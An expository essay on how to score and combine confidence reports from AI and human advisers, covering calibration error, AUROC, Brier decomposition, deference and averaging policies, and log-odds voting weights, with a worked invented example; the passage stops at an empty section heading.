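# Calibration and accuracy in AI advisers: when to discount a confident source in a human-AI team

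## What do accuracy, calibration and discrimination each measure?

People who consult an AI system and human colleagues before a decision get an answer from each, often with a number or phrase for how likely it is to be right. Someone then has to combine the answers into one judgment and decide how much each source's confidence should count. Weather forecasters, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names. A source can be good in one respect and useless in another that sounds almost the same, which is the first difficulty for a newcomer.

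An adviser is a person or AI system that gives an answer and a stated confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. The combiner is the person or formula that merges the advisers' answers and confidences into one judgment. Accuracy is the share of an adviser's answers that are correct, regardless of confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated adviser is right on about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well an adviser's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When discrimination is good, answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be correct.

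Discrimination goes by several names. Psychologists study it as part of metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) reviewed ways to measure how closely a person's confidence follows their accuracy from one trial to the next. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply the psychologists' term "metacognitive sensitivity" to AI systems and note that forecasters call it discrimination or resolution. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models, uses "failure prediction" for discrimination and "absolute calibration" for calibration.

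### Six advisers

In this invented example, six advisers answer the same yes/no questions. Before hearing from any of them, the combiner thinks yes and no are equally likely (even prior odds).

| Adviser | Stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on half the questions, 65% on the rest | 95% and 65%; 80% overall |
| B | 95% or 65%, by coin flip | 80% at either level |
| C | always 95% | 50% |
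| D | 99% where A says 95%, 90% where A says 65% | 95% and 65%; 80% overall |
| E | always 80% | 80% |
| F | 95% on a fifth of the questions, 50% on the rest | 95% and 50%; 59% overall |

Advisers A, B, D and E are equally accurate, so a combiner who had to copy one adviser's answers would have no reason to prefer one of these four to another.

### Three scores

The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. D is right 95% of the time when it says 99%, a gap of 0.04, and 65% of the time when it says 90%, a gap of 0.25. Each level covers half the questions, so D's ECE is 0.145. B's confidence is 0.15 too high on half its answers and 0.15 too low on the other half. ECE ignores the sign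 of each gap, so these don't cancel, and B's ECE is 0.15.

Real advisers state many different confidence values, so researchers group nearby ones into bins. The choice of bins can change the ECE even when the adviser's answers stay the same. If all of B's answers go into a single bin running from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the share correct are both 80%, so the ECE is zero.

Even with fine bins, an adviser can have an ECE of zero although its confidence never helps anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. E is an example, because it always says 80% and is right 80% of the time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give this as the standard reason to report a measure of discrimination as well. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes how to create the problem deliberately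 in any model by replacing its confidence on every item with its overall accuracy. Doing this to A would produce E. The model's answers stay the same and its ECE drops to zero, but its confidence no longer carries any information about individual answers.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer from the adviser has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation.

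A gives the 95% label to 59.4% of its correct answers (0.475 out of 0.80) and 12.5% of its wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer therefore has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.594 × 0.875 = 0.52. The two tie with probability 0.594 × 0.125 + 0.406 × 0.875 = 0.43. Adding half of 0.43 to 0.52 gives an AUROC of 0.73. Li and Steyvers use a formula suited to confidence on a continuous scale. If the log-odds of confidence (explained below) follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, and the centres lie d standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of one standard deviation gives 0.76.

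The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. D puts its answers in the same order as A, so it gets the same 0.73 despite its inflated numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that no order-preserving rescaling can change an AUROC. In psychology, *Measuring metacognitive performance* recommends the measure over simple correlations partly because it is unaffected by a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. However, according to *The future of metacognition research*, the AUROC of confidence still shifts when performance on the task itself shifts, so comparing it between advisers of very different accuracy takes some care.

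The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. C states 95% every time but is right only half the time. The squared difference is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 when it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 when it is wrong, so its score is 0.4525. If C had stated 50% every time, it would have scored 0.25.

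| Adviser | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.4525 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.73 |
| E | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.59 | 0 | 0.2095 | 0.65 |

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so poor calibration can hide good discrimination when the score is used alone. In the rows for D and E, E has the better Brier score, even though its confidence gives no information about which answers to trust and D's does. D scores worse because its confidence is badly inflated. *CALIBER* reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together for this sort of reason.

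### Two ways to be "confident but random"

When people dismiss a source as "confident but random", they could be describing either of two quite different advisers. C's answers are no better than chance, but it states 95% confidence in them. B is right four times in five, and a coin flip determines how confident it says it is in each answer.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) fit a statistical formula to merge human and machine judgments. They worry that an agent that is "a good predictor of outcomes but its confidence is random" might get too little weight for the wrong reason. They clearly mean an adviser like B, and the worry makes sense only for B. B's answers deserve 80% confidence whatever number comes with them, so a combiner who ignores B because its stated confidence is meaningless loses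 a good source, while ignoring C loses nothing.

AUROC can't distinguish the two, since both score 0.5. Neither can a single report, because "yes, 95%" looks the same from either. Telling them apart requires a record of which answers were right. F guesses as blindly as C on four questions in five, but it says 50% on those questions. Its low accuracy does much less harm because the combiner can see which answers are guesses.

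### Murphy's decomposition

B and D have almost the same ECE, 0.15 and 0.145, and intuitively there is something much more wrong with B. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the Brier score that makes this intuition precise. The version here follows Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, with the symbols adapted to advisers. Group the answers by stated confidence. For each group k, let w be the share of all answers that fall in it, P the stated confidence and f the share correct. Let a be the share correct overall. Then:

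- reliability = the sum over groups of w × (f − P)²
- resolution = the sum over groups of w × (f − a)²
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)
- Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration. The name is unfortunate because zero is the best value and larger values are worse. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better label. Resolution measures discrimination. It is zero when the share correct is the same at every level of confidence, and it grows as that share varies more between levels.

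B is right 80% of the time in both its groups, so its resolution is zero. Its reliability term is 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.0225 and its uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a Brier score of 0.0225 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.1825. D's reliability term is 0.5 × 0.04² + 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.0321. Its groups are right 95% and 65% of the time, each 0.15 away from the overall 0.80, so its resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. With the same uncertainty, its Brier score is 0.0321 − 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1696. D is worse calibrated than B as measured by the reliability term, because squaring gives more weight to its one large gap, but its resolution more than makes up for this and gives it the lower, better score.

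Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the improvement in Brier score from recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the share correct observed at that level. Recalibration turns D into A, with a score of 0.1375. It turns B into E, with a score of 0.16, and cannot improve B further. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) report a similar contrast in small language models, where stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among repeated answers, but also only half its resolution.

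Resolution and AUROC both measure discrimination, but they can rank advisers differently. F has a higher resolution than A, 0.0324 against 0.0225, but a lower AUROC, 0.65 against 0.73. F's answers at 95% confidence are right far more often than its average of 59%, and resolution squares that difference, so it counts heavily. But F gives 50% confidence to two-thirds of its correct answers and nearly all its wrong ones, and AUROC treats each pair of a correct and a wrong answer at 50% as a tie. F also has more uncertainty to resolve. As a fraction of uncertainty, A's resolution is slightly higher, at 14% against F's 13%.

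### Scoring the event or the answer

Murphy's formulas came from weather forecasting, where the forecaster gives the probability of an event such as rain. In the figures so far, the event has been that the adviser's own answer is correct. On yes/no questions, one can score the same reports as probabilities that the adviser is correct or as probabilities that the answer is yes. The Brier score is the same both ways, but it divides differently into its components, and resolution can change from zero to a large value.

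Suppose half of E's answers are yes, and it is equally accurate on its yes and no answers. "Yes, 80%" is an 80% forecast of yes, and "no, 80%" is a 20% forecast of yes. Yes is correct 80% of the time after the first report and 20% of the time after the second, against a base rate of 50%. Scored as forecasts of yes, E's reports therefore have a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09 and an uncertainty of 0.25. Scored as forecasts of whether E's own answer is correct, they have a resolution of zero and an uncertainty of 0.16. E is perfectly calibrated, so its Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.16 in both cases.

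| Adviser | Reliability | Resolution, scoring the answer | Uncertainty, scoring the answer | Resolution, scoring the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1125 |
| B | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.0321 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1125 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| F | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.2419 | 0.0405 |

With even prior odds, resolution for the event (the last column) exceeds resolution for the answers by exactly (a − 0.5)², where a is accuracy. Resolution for the event therefore includes credit for being right. B and C both have zero resolution when their answers are scored, but their resolutions differ when the event is scored.

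Psychologists apply the same distinction to AUROC. Type 1 AUROC measures how well responses separate states of the world, and type 2 AUROC measures how well confidence separates right responses from wrong ones. E's type 1 AUROC is 0.80 and its type 2 AUROC is 0.50. Li and Steyvers warn that the type 2 figure is not the AUROC that machine-learning papers normally report. A paper could therefore truthfully report 0.80 for a system whose confidence is no guide to which answers to trust. Merkle and Hartman found a related problem in a geopolitical forecasting tournament with questions on many topics. The choice of which outcome to count as "the event" was often arbitrary, but it affected the base rate and therefore the calibration and discrimination values. They averaged over many random relabellings to get stable numbers.

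Scoring the answer also changes what the uncertainty term depends on. In weather forecasting, that term depends on the climate, which the forecaster can't control, but when we score the answer, it depends on the adviser's own accuracy. On questions with many possible answers, an adviser that is right 10% of the time and always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, better than A's 0.1375. It earns that score by correctly estimating how often it is right, but 90% of its answers are wrong, so accuracy needs its own column.

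### Looser meanings of "calibrated"

Many papers call confidence calibrated on weaker grounds than the definition above. Yáñez and colleagues call it well calibrated when accuracy rises with confidence. For the language models in their neuroscience test, they measured confidence as the difference in perplexity (how surprising a model finds a text) between two versions of an abstract. That difference isn't a probability, so it can't match the proportion of correct answers. Their human experts rated their confidence with a slider, and were right 63.2% of the time at low confidence, 66.5% at moderate and 81.9% at high. This is decent evidence of discrimination, which is what their method needs, but it doesn't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

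Another loose sense of calibration compares only average confidence with average accuracy. A review of ageing research, *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, counts people as calibrated if they believe they got 75% of the items right and they did. Merkle and Hartman call the squared difference between the two averages "calibration-in-the-large".

Whether B or D counts as calibrated depends on which of these two senses is used. D passes the test that Yáñez and colleagues use because its accuracy rises with its confidence, and B fails it. B passes the test of averages because its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, while D fails because its average confidence, 94.5%, doesn't match its accuracy. Neither is calibrated under the strict definition.

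### Log-odds

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all measure an adviser's performance over many questions. A combiner with a single report needs to know how far that report should move the judgment, which is easier to express in log-odds than in probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% is 0, 65% is 0.62, 80% is 1.39, 95% is 2.94 and 99% is 4.60.

On the log-odds scale, you combine independent pieces of evidence by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. It says yes with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, so its yes has a likelihood ratio of 4, whose logarithm is 1.39. If two such advisers make their errors independently and both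 say yes, the logarithms sum to 2.77, which moves someone who started at 50% to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the advisers disagree, the sum is zero and that person stays at 50%.

Calibration errors also look different in log-odds. D states 99% when its accuracy is 95%, and 90% when its accuracy is 65%. ECE counts the second gap as six times worse, but in log-odds the gaps are 1.65 and 1.58, so D overstates the odds about fivefold in both cases. This is because a few percentage points near certainty represent a lot of evidence. When C states 95%, the log-odds are 2.94 but should be zero. B's answers should always have log-odds of 1.39, so its 95% is 1.56 too high and its 65% is 0.77 too low.

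## Should another's stated confidence be adopted, averaged or treated as evidence?

A combiner who hears "yes, 95%" has to decide how much to change their own probability. Philosophers and statisticians have defended four policies. The combiner can adopt the stated confidence, average it with their own, multiply the two sets of odds, or treat the report as evidence, like a reading from an instrument whose reliability they must know independently.

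One case shows how much these policies can differ. A calibrated human has studied a question and puts the probability of yes at 25%. They then consult adviser C, who always states 95% confidence and is right half the time. Suppose C says yes half the time, whether the true answer is yes or no.

| Policy | Probability of yes if C says yes | If C says no | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 95% | 5% | 0.453 |
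| Average | 60% | 15% | 0.254 |
| Multiply the odds | 86% | 2% | 0.403 |
| Treat as evidence | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |

Only treating the report as evidence leaves the human's judgment intact. Under the other policies, the human's probability moves up or down with C's report, which is effectively a coin flip. Of these, averaging does the least damage, but its score is still slightly worse than the 0.25 the human would get by ignoring everything and saying 50%.

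C is a worthless adviser, and a policy that fails with C might do well with a better one. Each of the four policies gives the right answer under some assumption about the adviser.

### Adopting the number

Adopting someone's confidence means deferring to them. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a definition based on terminology from Gaifman (1988). You treat an adviser as an expert on a subject if, for any claim H within it,

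- P(H | the adviser gives H probability x) = x

Elga gives the example of deferring to a local weather forecaster. If she gives rain a 60% chance, so does he. He defers to her information, which includes everything he knows about the weather and more, and to her judgment in using it. But her judgment might be impaired because she is drunk, or he might know something she doesn't, such as that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she gives rain a 5% chance without knowing about the seeding, he should instead adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Elga calls an adviser a "guru" if you defer to her in this modified way.

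Even so, he thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she was crazy. And nobody should be certain of their ability to pick good advisers.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, find a different fault in the definition. Many experts are unsure whether their own opinions deserve deference. An expert might be 70% sure that hers are the best-informed probabilities available. If you suppose that they are, you become 100% sure of it, so you can't match her 70%. Some philosophers repair this by having you adopt what the expert would think after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too permissive. If an expert gives possibility *a* 20% when it is true and 80% when it is false, she will lose every even-money bet on *a*. Yet if you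 give *a* 50%, you can satisfy the repaired principle and so count as deferring to her.

Under their test, you defer to an expert if you would rather have every decision made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates: on learning that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate must be at least t too. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) summarises a further equivalence, that you trust a source about a quantity in this sense if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate about that quantity as you are.

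C fails both versions. On an even-money bet of $1, the human would back "no" and expect to gain 50 cents, while C's choice has an expected gain of zero. The human also expects a Brier score of 0.188 from their own 25% forecast and a worse score of 0.453 from C.

Letting an adviser decide is still not the same as copying its number. Dorst and colleagues note that the two come apart when you defer on one subject only, such as tomorrow's weather. In this invented record, a forecaster covers 240 days:

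| Forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 100 | 70 |
| 25% | 100 | 30 |
| 0% | 20 | 0 |

Each day you can take a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so you need a 72% chance of rain to break even. If you follow the forecasts, you bet on the 120 days with forecasts of 75% or 100%. It rains on 90 of them and you gain $360. Never betting gains nothing, and betting every day loses $5,280. So following the forecasts is better than either fixed choice, even though it rains on only 70% of the days with a 75% forecast. If you knew the forecaster's record, you could gain $560 by betting only on the 100% days.

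### Averaging

In a linear pool, the combiner's new probability is a weighted average of the stated probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace the method to Stone (1961) and call the equally weighted version the most popular way to aggregate expert forecasts. The main argument for the method is its practical record. The 2017 paper quotes Winkler and Poses, who judged in 1993 that plain averages did at least as well as more sophisticated methods.

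Averaging is exactly right when the human knows that either they or the adviser has the correct probability, but has no idea which. The chance of yes is then half of 25% plus half of 95%, which is 60%. But this assumes that only one of them is worth listening to, and more often each has seen part of the evidence.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) object that averaging never counts agreement as support. In a case they borrow from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. Averaging lowers the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the second opinion confirms the dosage. This happens because an average can never be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it.

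The result of averaging can also depend on the order in which a person hears the opinions. Someone at 30% who averages with a colleague at 50%, and then with another at 80%, ends at 60%. If they hear the colleague at 80% first, they end at 52.5%. Averaging all three estimates at once gives 53.3%.

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. Suppose two copies of adviser E, who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, make errors independently on questions where yes and no are equally likely. They agree on 68% of questions. When they agree, their average is 80%, but their shared answer is right 94% of the time, the figure found earlier by adding log-odds.

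A short calculation shows why this happens in general. Let Y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, let p and q be two calibrated forecasts of yes, and let Z = wp + (1 − w)q be their average. E[ ] is the mean over many questions.

- Because p is calibrated, Y averages p on the questions where the forecast is p, so E[Yp] = E[p²]. Likewise E[Yq] = E[q²].
- Therefore E[YZ] = wE[p²] + (1 − w)E[q²].
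- If Z were calibrated too, E[YZ] would equal E[Z²].
- But E[Z²] = wE[p²] + (1 − w)E[q²] − w(1 − w)E[(p − q)²], which is smaller whenever the two forecasts sometimes differ.

The gap is always in the same direction. Outcomes rise more steeply with Z than they should, so the average is on the whole underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting correct this by passing the average through a fitted curve, which in the example would move 80% to 94% and leave 50% unchanged. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) later applied this and related methods to stock returns and to daily temperatures in Seattle. The curve has to be fitted to past outcomes, so a combiner who has only today's reports can't use it.

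Caution in combining estimates does give some protection when advisers share evidence. If the two copies of E had simply repeated the same source, they would always agree, and the correct combined figure would still be 80%. A combiner who raised it to 94% would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplication in place of averaging. If your probability is p and the adviser's is q, your new probability is

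- pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

In terms of odds, this formula multiplies your odds by the adviser's. George Boole appears to have been the first to publish it, in an 1857 article on testimony. The two doctors have odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, so their combined odds are about 768 to 1, a probability of more than 99.8%. An adviser who is 50% confident has odds of 1 to 1, which leaves your odds unchanged. The order in which you combine the opinions doesn't affect the result.

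The formula also reproduces a well-known but odd fact about juries. If jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, only the difference between the votes on each side matters, so ten unanimous votes for a verdict are as strong as 1,010 votes for and 1,000 against. Averaging depends on the ratio of votes instead, and would put the second jury close to 50%.

Easwaran and colleagues offer multiplication as a heuristic. They regard full Bayesian updating as the correct standard, and show that multiplying gives the same result when the adviser's reports follow a particular pattern. In their example, an adviser reports in steps of a tenth and gives a claim 90% with probability 9/55 if the claim is true and 1/55 if it is false. The report is nine times as likely if the claim is true, which matches the 9-to-1 odds that 90% represents. Multiplying is correct whenever these two ratios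 match, so using it means taking the stated confidence at face value as a measure of the adviser's evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), defend the same rule with a result Dietrich published in 2010. For opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

Multiplying the human's odds by C's stated odds of 19 to 1 raises the human's probability from 25% to 86%, even though C's evidence is uninformative. If the adviser had been calibrated, had started from even odds and had evidence independent of the human's, 86% would have been correct and the 60% from averaging would have been too low.

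Taking an adviser's stated confidence at face value can mislead even when the adviser is excellent. Three friends in Southern California all know that about 80% of days there are sunny. If two of them give an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, they have told the third nothing new, yet multiplying the odds from all three reports would raise the forecast from 80% to 98%. Easwaran and colleagues correct this by moving the "break-even point", the report that counts as no evidence, from 50% to 80%. The combiner divides each friend's reported odds by the odds they all began with, which leaves only what that friend has added.

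Advisers who have already talked to each other cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, one person is at 80% and two others are at 60%. Multiplying all three people's odds gives 90%. But if the two at 60% first update on each other, each arrives at 69%, and multiplying the odds then gives 95%, because the pair's original opinions are counted twice.

### Treating the report as evidence

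These corrections all require the combiner to know something about how the adviser's reports come about. Treating a report as evidence bases the whole calculation on this knowledge. Easwaran and colleagues trace the approach in decision analysis to Winkler (1968) and Morris (1974), whose work led to the idea of a decision-maker who receives everyone's opinions as data. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), the philosopher Roger White writes that we treat other people as thermometers when we use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts.

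The formula is Bayes' theorem in odds form:

- posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | true) / P(report | false)

The report consists of both the answer and the stated confidence, in this case "yes, 95%". C makes this report with probability 0.5 whether the correct answer is yes or no, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the human's odds remain 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. In this calculation, the 95% only identifies which report C made. To use the report as evidence, the combiner has to find out how often C makes it when the correct answer is yes and how often when it is no.

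Combining several reports by multiplying their likelihood ratios assumes that the judgments are independent given the truth, meaning that once you know the right answer, one adviser's report doesn't help you predict another's. Easwaran and colleagues point out that one high report still makes another more likely, because good advisers tend to agree when they are responding to the same fact. A shared error or a shared source of evidence breaks the assumption. The human's own 25% counts as one of the judgments here, so a report from an adviser who had read the human's notes would need a smaller likelihood ratio.

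An adviser's accuracy doesn't determine the likelihood ratio of its answers. Suppose yes is correct on a quarter of questions, and an adviser says yes to all of those and to two-thirds of the rest. It is right half the time, like C, but its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and its "no" is never wrong. The combiner needs to know how often the adviser says yes when yes is correct and how often it says yes when it isn't, which a single accuracy figure combines.

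In any one case, the other policies amount to assuming a likelihood ratio without checking it. A human who goes from 25% to 95% by adopting C's number is treating "yes, 95%" as 57 times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no. Multiplying implies a ratio of 19, and averaging implies 4.5. The human could have compared all three ratios with C's record.

### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

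A good calibration record is not enough reason to adopt an adviser's stated confidence, even if events the adviser gave an 80% chance have always happened 80% of the time. The standard counterexample, discussed by the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983, is a forecaster who always states the base rate. If it rains on one day in five and a forecaster says 20% every day, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated without needing to know any meteorology.

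Now suppose the human has seen a storm on the radar and correctly estimates a 70% chance of rain on days like this. Adopting the forecast would lower their estimate to 20%, averaging the two probabilities would give 45%, and multiplying the odds would give 37%. But the forecaster gives 20% whether or not rain is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the human should stay at 70%.

Deferring to a forecaster requires more than calibration. A forecaster is calibrated at 20% if the event happens on about 20% of all the days they give that forecast. Elga's condition for deference concerns only those days on which the person using the forecast also knows what they know today. The 20% figure can be right across all the days and badly wrong for that subset. Someone with no information of their own can safely adopt any calibrated number, because for them the two sets of days are the same.

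The accuracy test from *Deference Done Better* leads to the same conclusion, as long as the combiner applies it to the day in question. On a day with a 70% chance of rain, the human should expect a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.46 from the forecaster, even though the forecaster's long-run score is 0.16.

This forecaster is also easy to confuse with adviser E. Its daily forecast can be written as an answer with a confidence, "no, 80%", and its scores are then the same as E's. But E is worth consulting, because it sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and its answers track the truth. We can separate the two by scoring the probability each gives to the event instead of its confidence in its answer, because only E then has any resolution.

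### What if the combiner doesn't know the likelihoods?

One objection to treating reports as evidence is that the person combining them often lacks the necessary probabilities. Easwaran and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is why they want a heuristic. In their example, you meet a professor from a distant university. You may decide to trust her on some question, but you hadn't heard of her a minute ago, so you can't have prior opinions about how likely she was to report each possible probability.

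The number of probabilities the combiner needs is also a problem. Two yes/no claims have four possible combinations of answers. An adviser who spreads probability over them in steps of a quarter has 35 possible reports, so the combiner needs probabilities for 140 combinations of correct answers and reports. With two advisers who report in tenths, the combiner needs more than 300,000 probabilities.

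I think the objection is right about full likelihood functions, but the combiner needs only the likelihood ratio for the report it received. Easwaran and colleagues show that very different advisers can share that ratio. An adviser who nearly always stays close to 50% and one who ranges widely can deserve the same response when they both say 90%, because anything that makes a report rarer or more common whether or not the claim is true cancels out. Their modifications require even less, perhaps a break-even point or a weight that the combiner applies as an exponent to the odds. Five advisers whose opinions overlap so much that they are worth only three independent ones could each get a weight of 3/5, while C would get a weight of zero.

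A human can also use a source's answer without knowing which kind of source it is, provided they have a view about what kinds are possible. For example, a human might think a source that always states 95% is equally likely to be a coin-flipper like C or to be right 80% of the time. The source then says yes with probability 0.65 if yes is correct and 0.35 if it isn't. This gives a ratio of 1.86 and moves the human from 25% to 38%, far below the 86% they would reach by multiplying their odds by the source's stated odds.

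Under Elga's equal weight view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of this sort. That is the only number the view needs. Elga says the view does not in general call for averaging, though people often read it that way. The probability can depend on the circumstances of the disagreement. If you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill and you get $28 while your friend gets $280, you can favour your own answer, because you would have said in advance that a result which struck you as absurd was probably the mistaken one. In the case of C, the human leans towards no at 75% and C's answer is a coin flip, so the human should expect to be right in 75% of such disagreements. The probability of yes is therefore 25%, the same as the Bayes formula gives.

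The 75% relies on knowing that the human is calibrated and that C is not. White asks what happens if you treat yourself as a thermometer too. You then seem unable to favour your own convictions over someone else's without some prior reason to think you are more reliable, although he suggests that the situation may be less bad than it looks. Elga argues that the disagreement itself can't supply this reason. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident that she was right in each disagreement, she could become almost certain that she was the better judge just by comparing their answers, which Elga calls absurd. A human who dismisses C because C keeps disagreeing makes the same mistake, even though C really is worthless. The human needs to see which answers turned out to be correct.

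## When should the confidence be discounted, and when the answer?

On yes/no questions, a combiner can usually calculate a report's likelihood ratio just from how often the adviser's past answers at the same stated confidence were correct.

### The weight of an answer

Suppose an adviser states confidence c on a fraction r of yes-or-no questions and is correct on a fraction q of those. Suppose too that r and q are the same whether the right answer is yes or no. The adviser now answers "yes" with confidence c.

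- If the right answer is yes, the adviser makes this report by using confidence c and being correct, which has probability r × q.
- If the right answer is no, it makes this report by using confidence c and being wrong, which has probability r × (1 − q).
- The likelihood ratio is therefore q / (1 − q), and its logarithm is ln(q / (1 − q)).

This logarithm is the weight of the answer. The combiner adds it to their own log-odds for yes if the adviser says yes, and subtracts it if the adviser says no. The fraction r cancels, so how often the adviser uses this level of confidence makes no difference. The stated confidence c doesn't appear in the result either, and the combiner uses it only to choose which of the adviser's past answers to look up. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose reports of 80% come true 60% of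 the time, and so function as 60% for anyone making a decision.

The derivation assumes that the adviser is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If it isn't, the combiner needs different weights for its yes and its no, as with the adviser in the last section that said yes too often. The combiner can add the weight to their own log-odds only if their judgment and the adviser's are independent given the truth.

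### The same formula in voting

Voting theorists found this formula by asking how much each committee member's vote should count. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered people who share a goal but differ in how often they identify the right course of action. If their votes are independent and both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, the group is correct most often when each vote has weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that person's accuracy. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the rule again for combining experts' predictions.

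Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof that compares each pattern of right and wrong votes with its opposite. Suppose a person with 90% accuracy votes yes and two people with 60% accuracy vote no. The probability that the first is right and the other two are wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so yes is four times as likely as no. The log-odds weights give the same result, since 2.20 − 2 × 0.405 = 1.39, which is ln 4. Because the weighted vote always picks the more likely answer, no other rule can be right more often.

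The weak voters in such a group are still useful. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of a group of five with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the best members alone. Under the log-odds weights, the two best members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%. Each person's weight depends only on their own accuracy, so it stays the same if they join a different group, although their influence on the outcome may change a lot.

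This theorem assumes that each person has a single accuracy and states no confidence. An adviser who states confidence can be treated as a different voter at each confidence level, with a separate weight for each. If the combiner knows only that two independent advisers like A are each right 80% of the time overall, both get a weight of 1.39, every disagreement is a tie, and the combiner is right 80% of the time. With weights of 2.94 at 95% confidence and 0.62 at 65%, the combiner follows whichever adviser is more confident and is right 87.5% of the time.

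All of this assumes that the judgments are independent. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is bound to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, every voter has an accuracy of 60%, and the majority is right 81% of the time. But a unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the voter who is bound to be wrong. Reversing unanimous votes and otherwise following the majority raises the accuracy to 82%. For less contrived cases, they suggest grouping voters with related judgments into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were one voter.

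### Applying the weights to the six advisers

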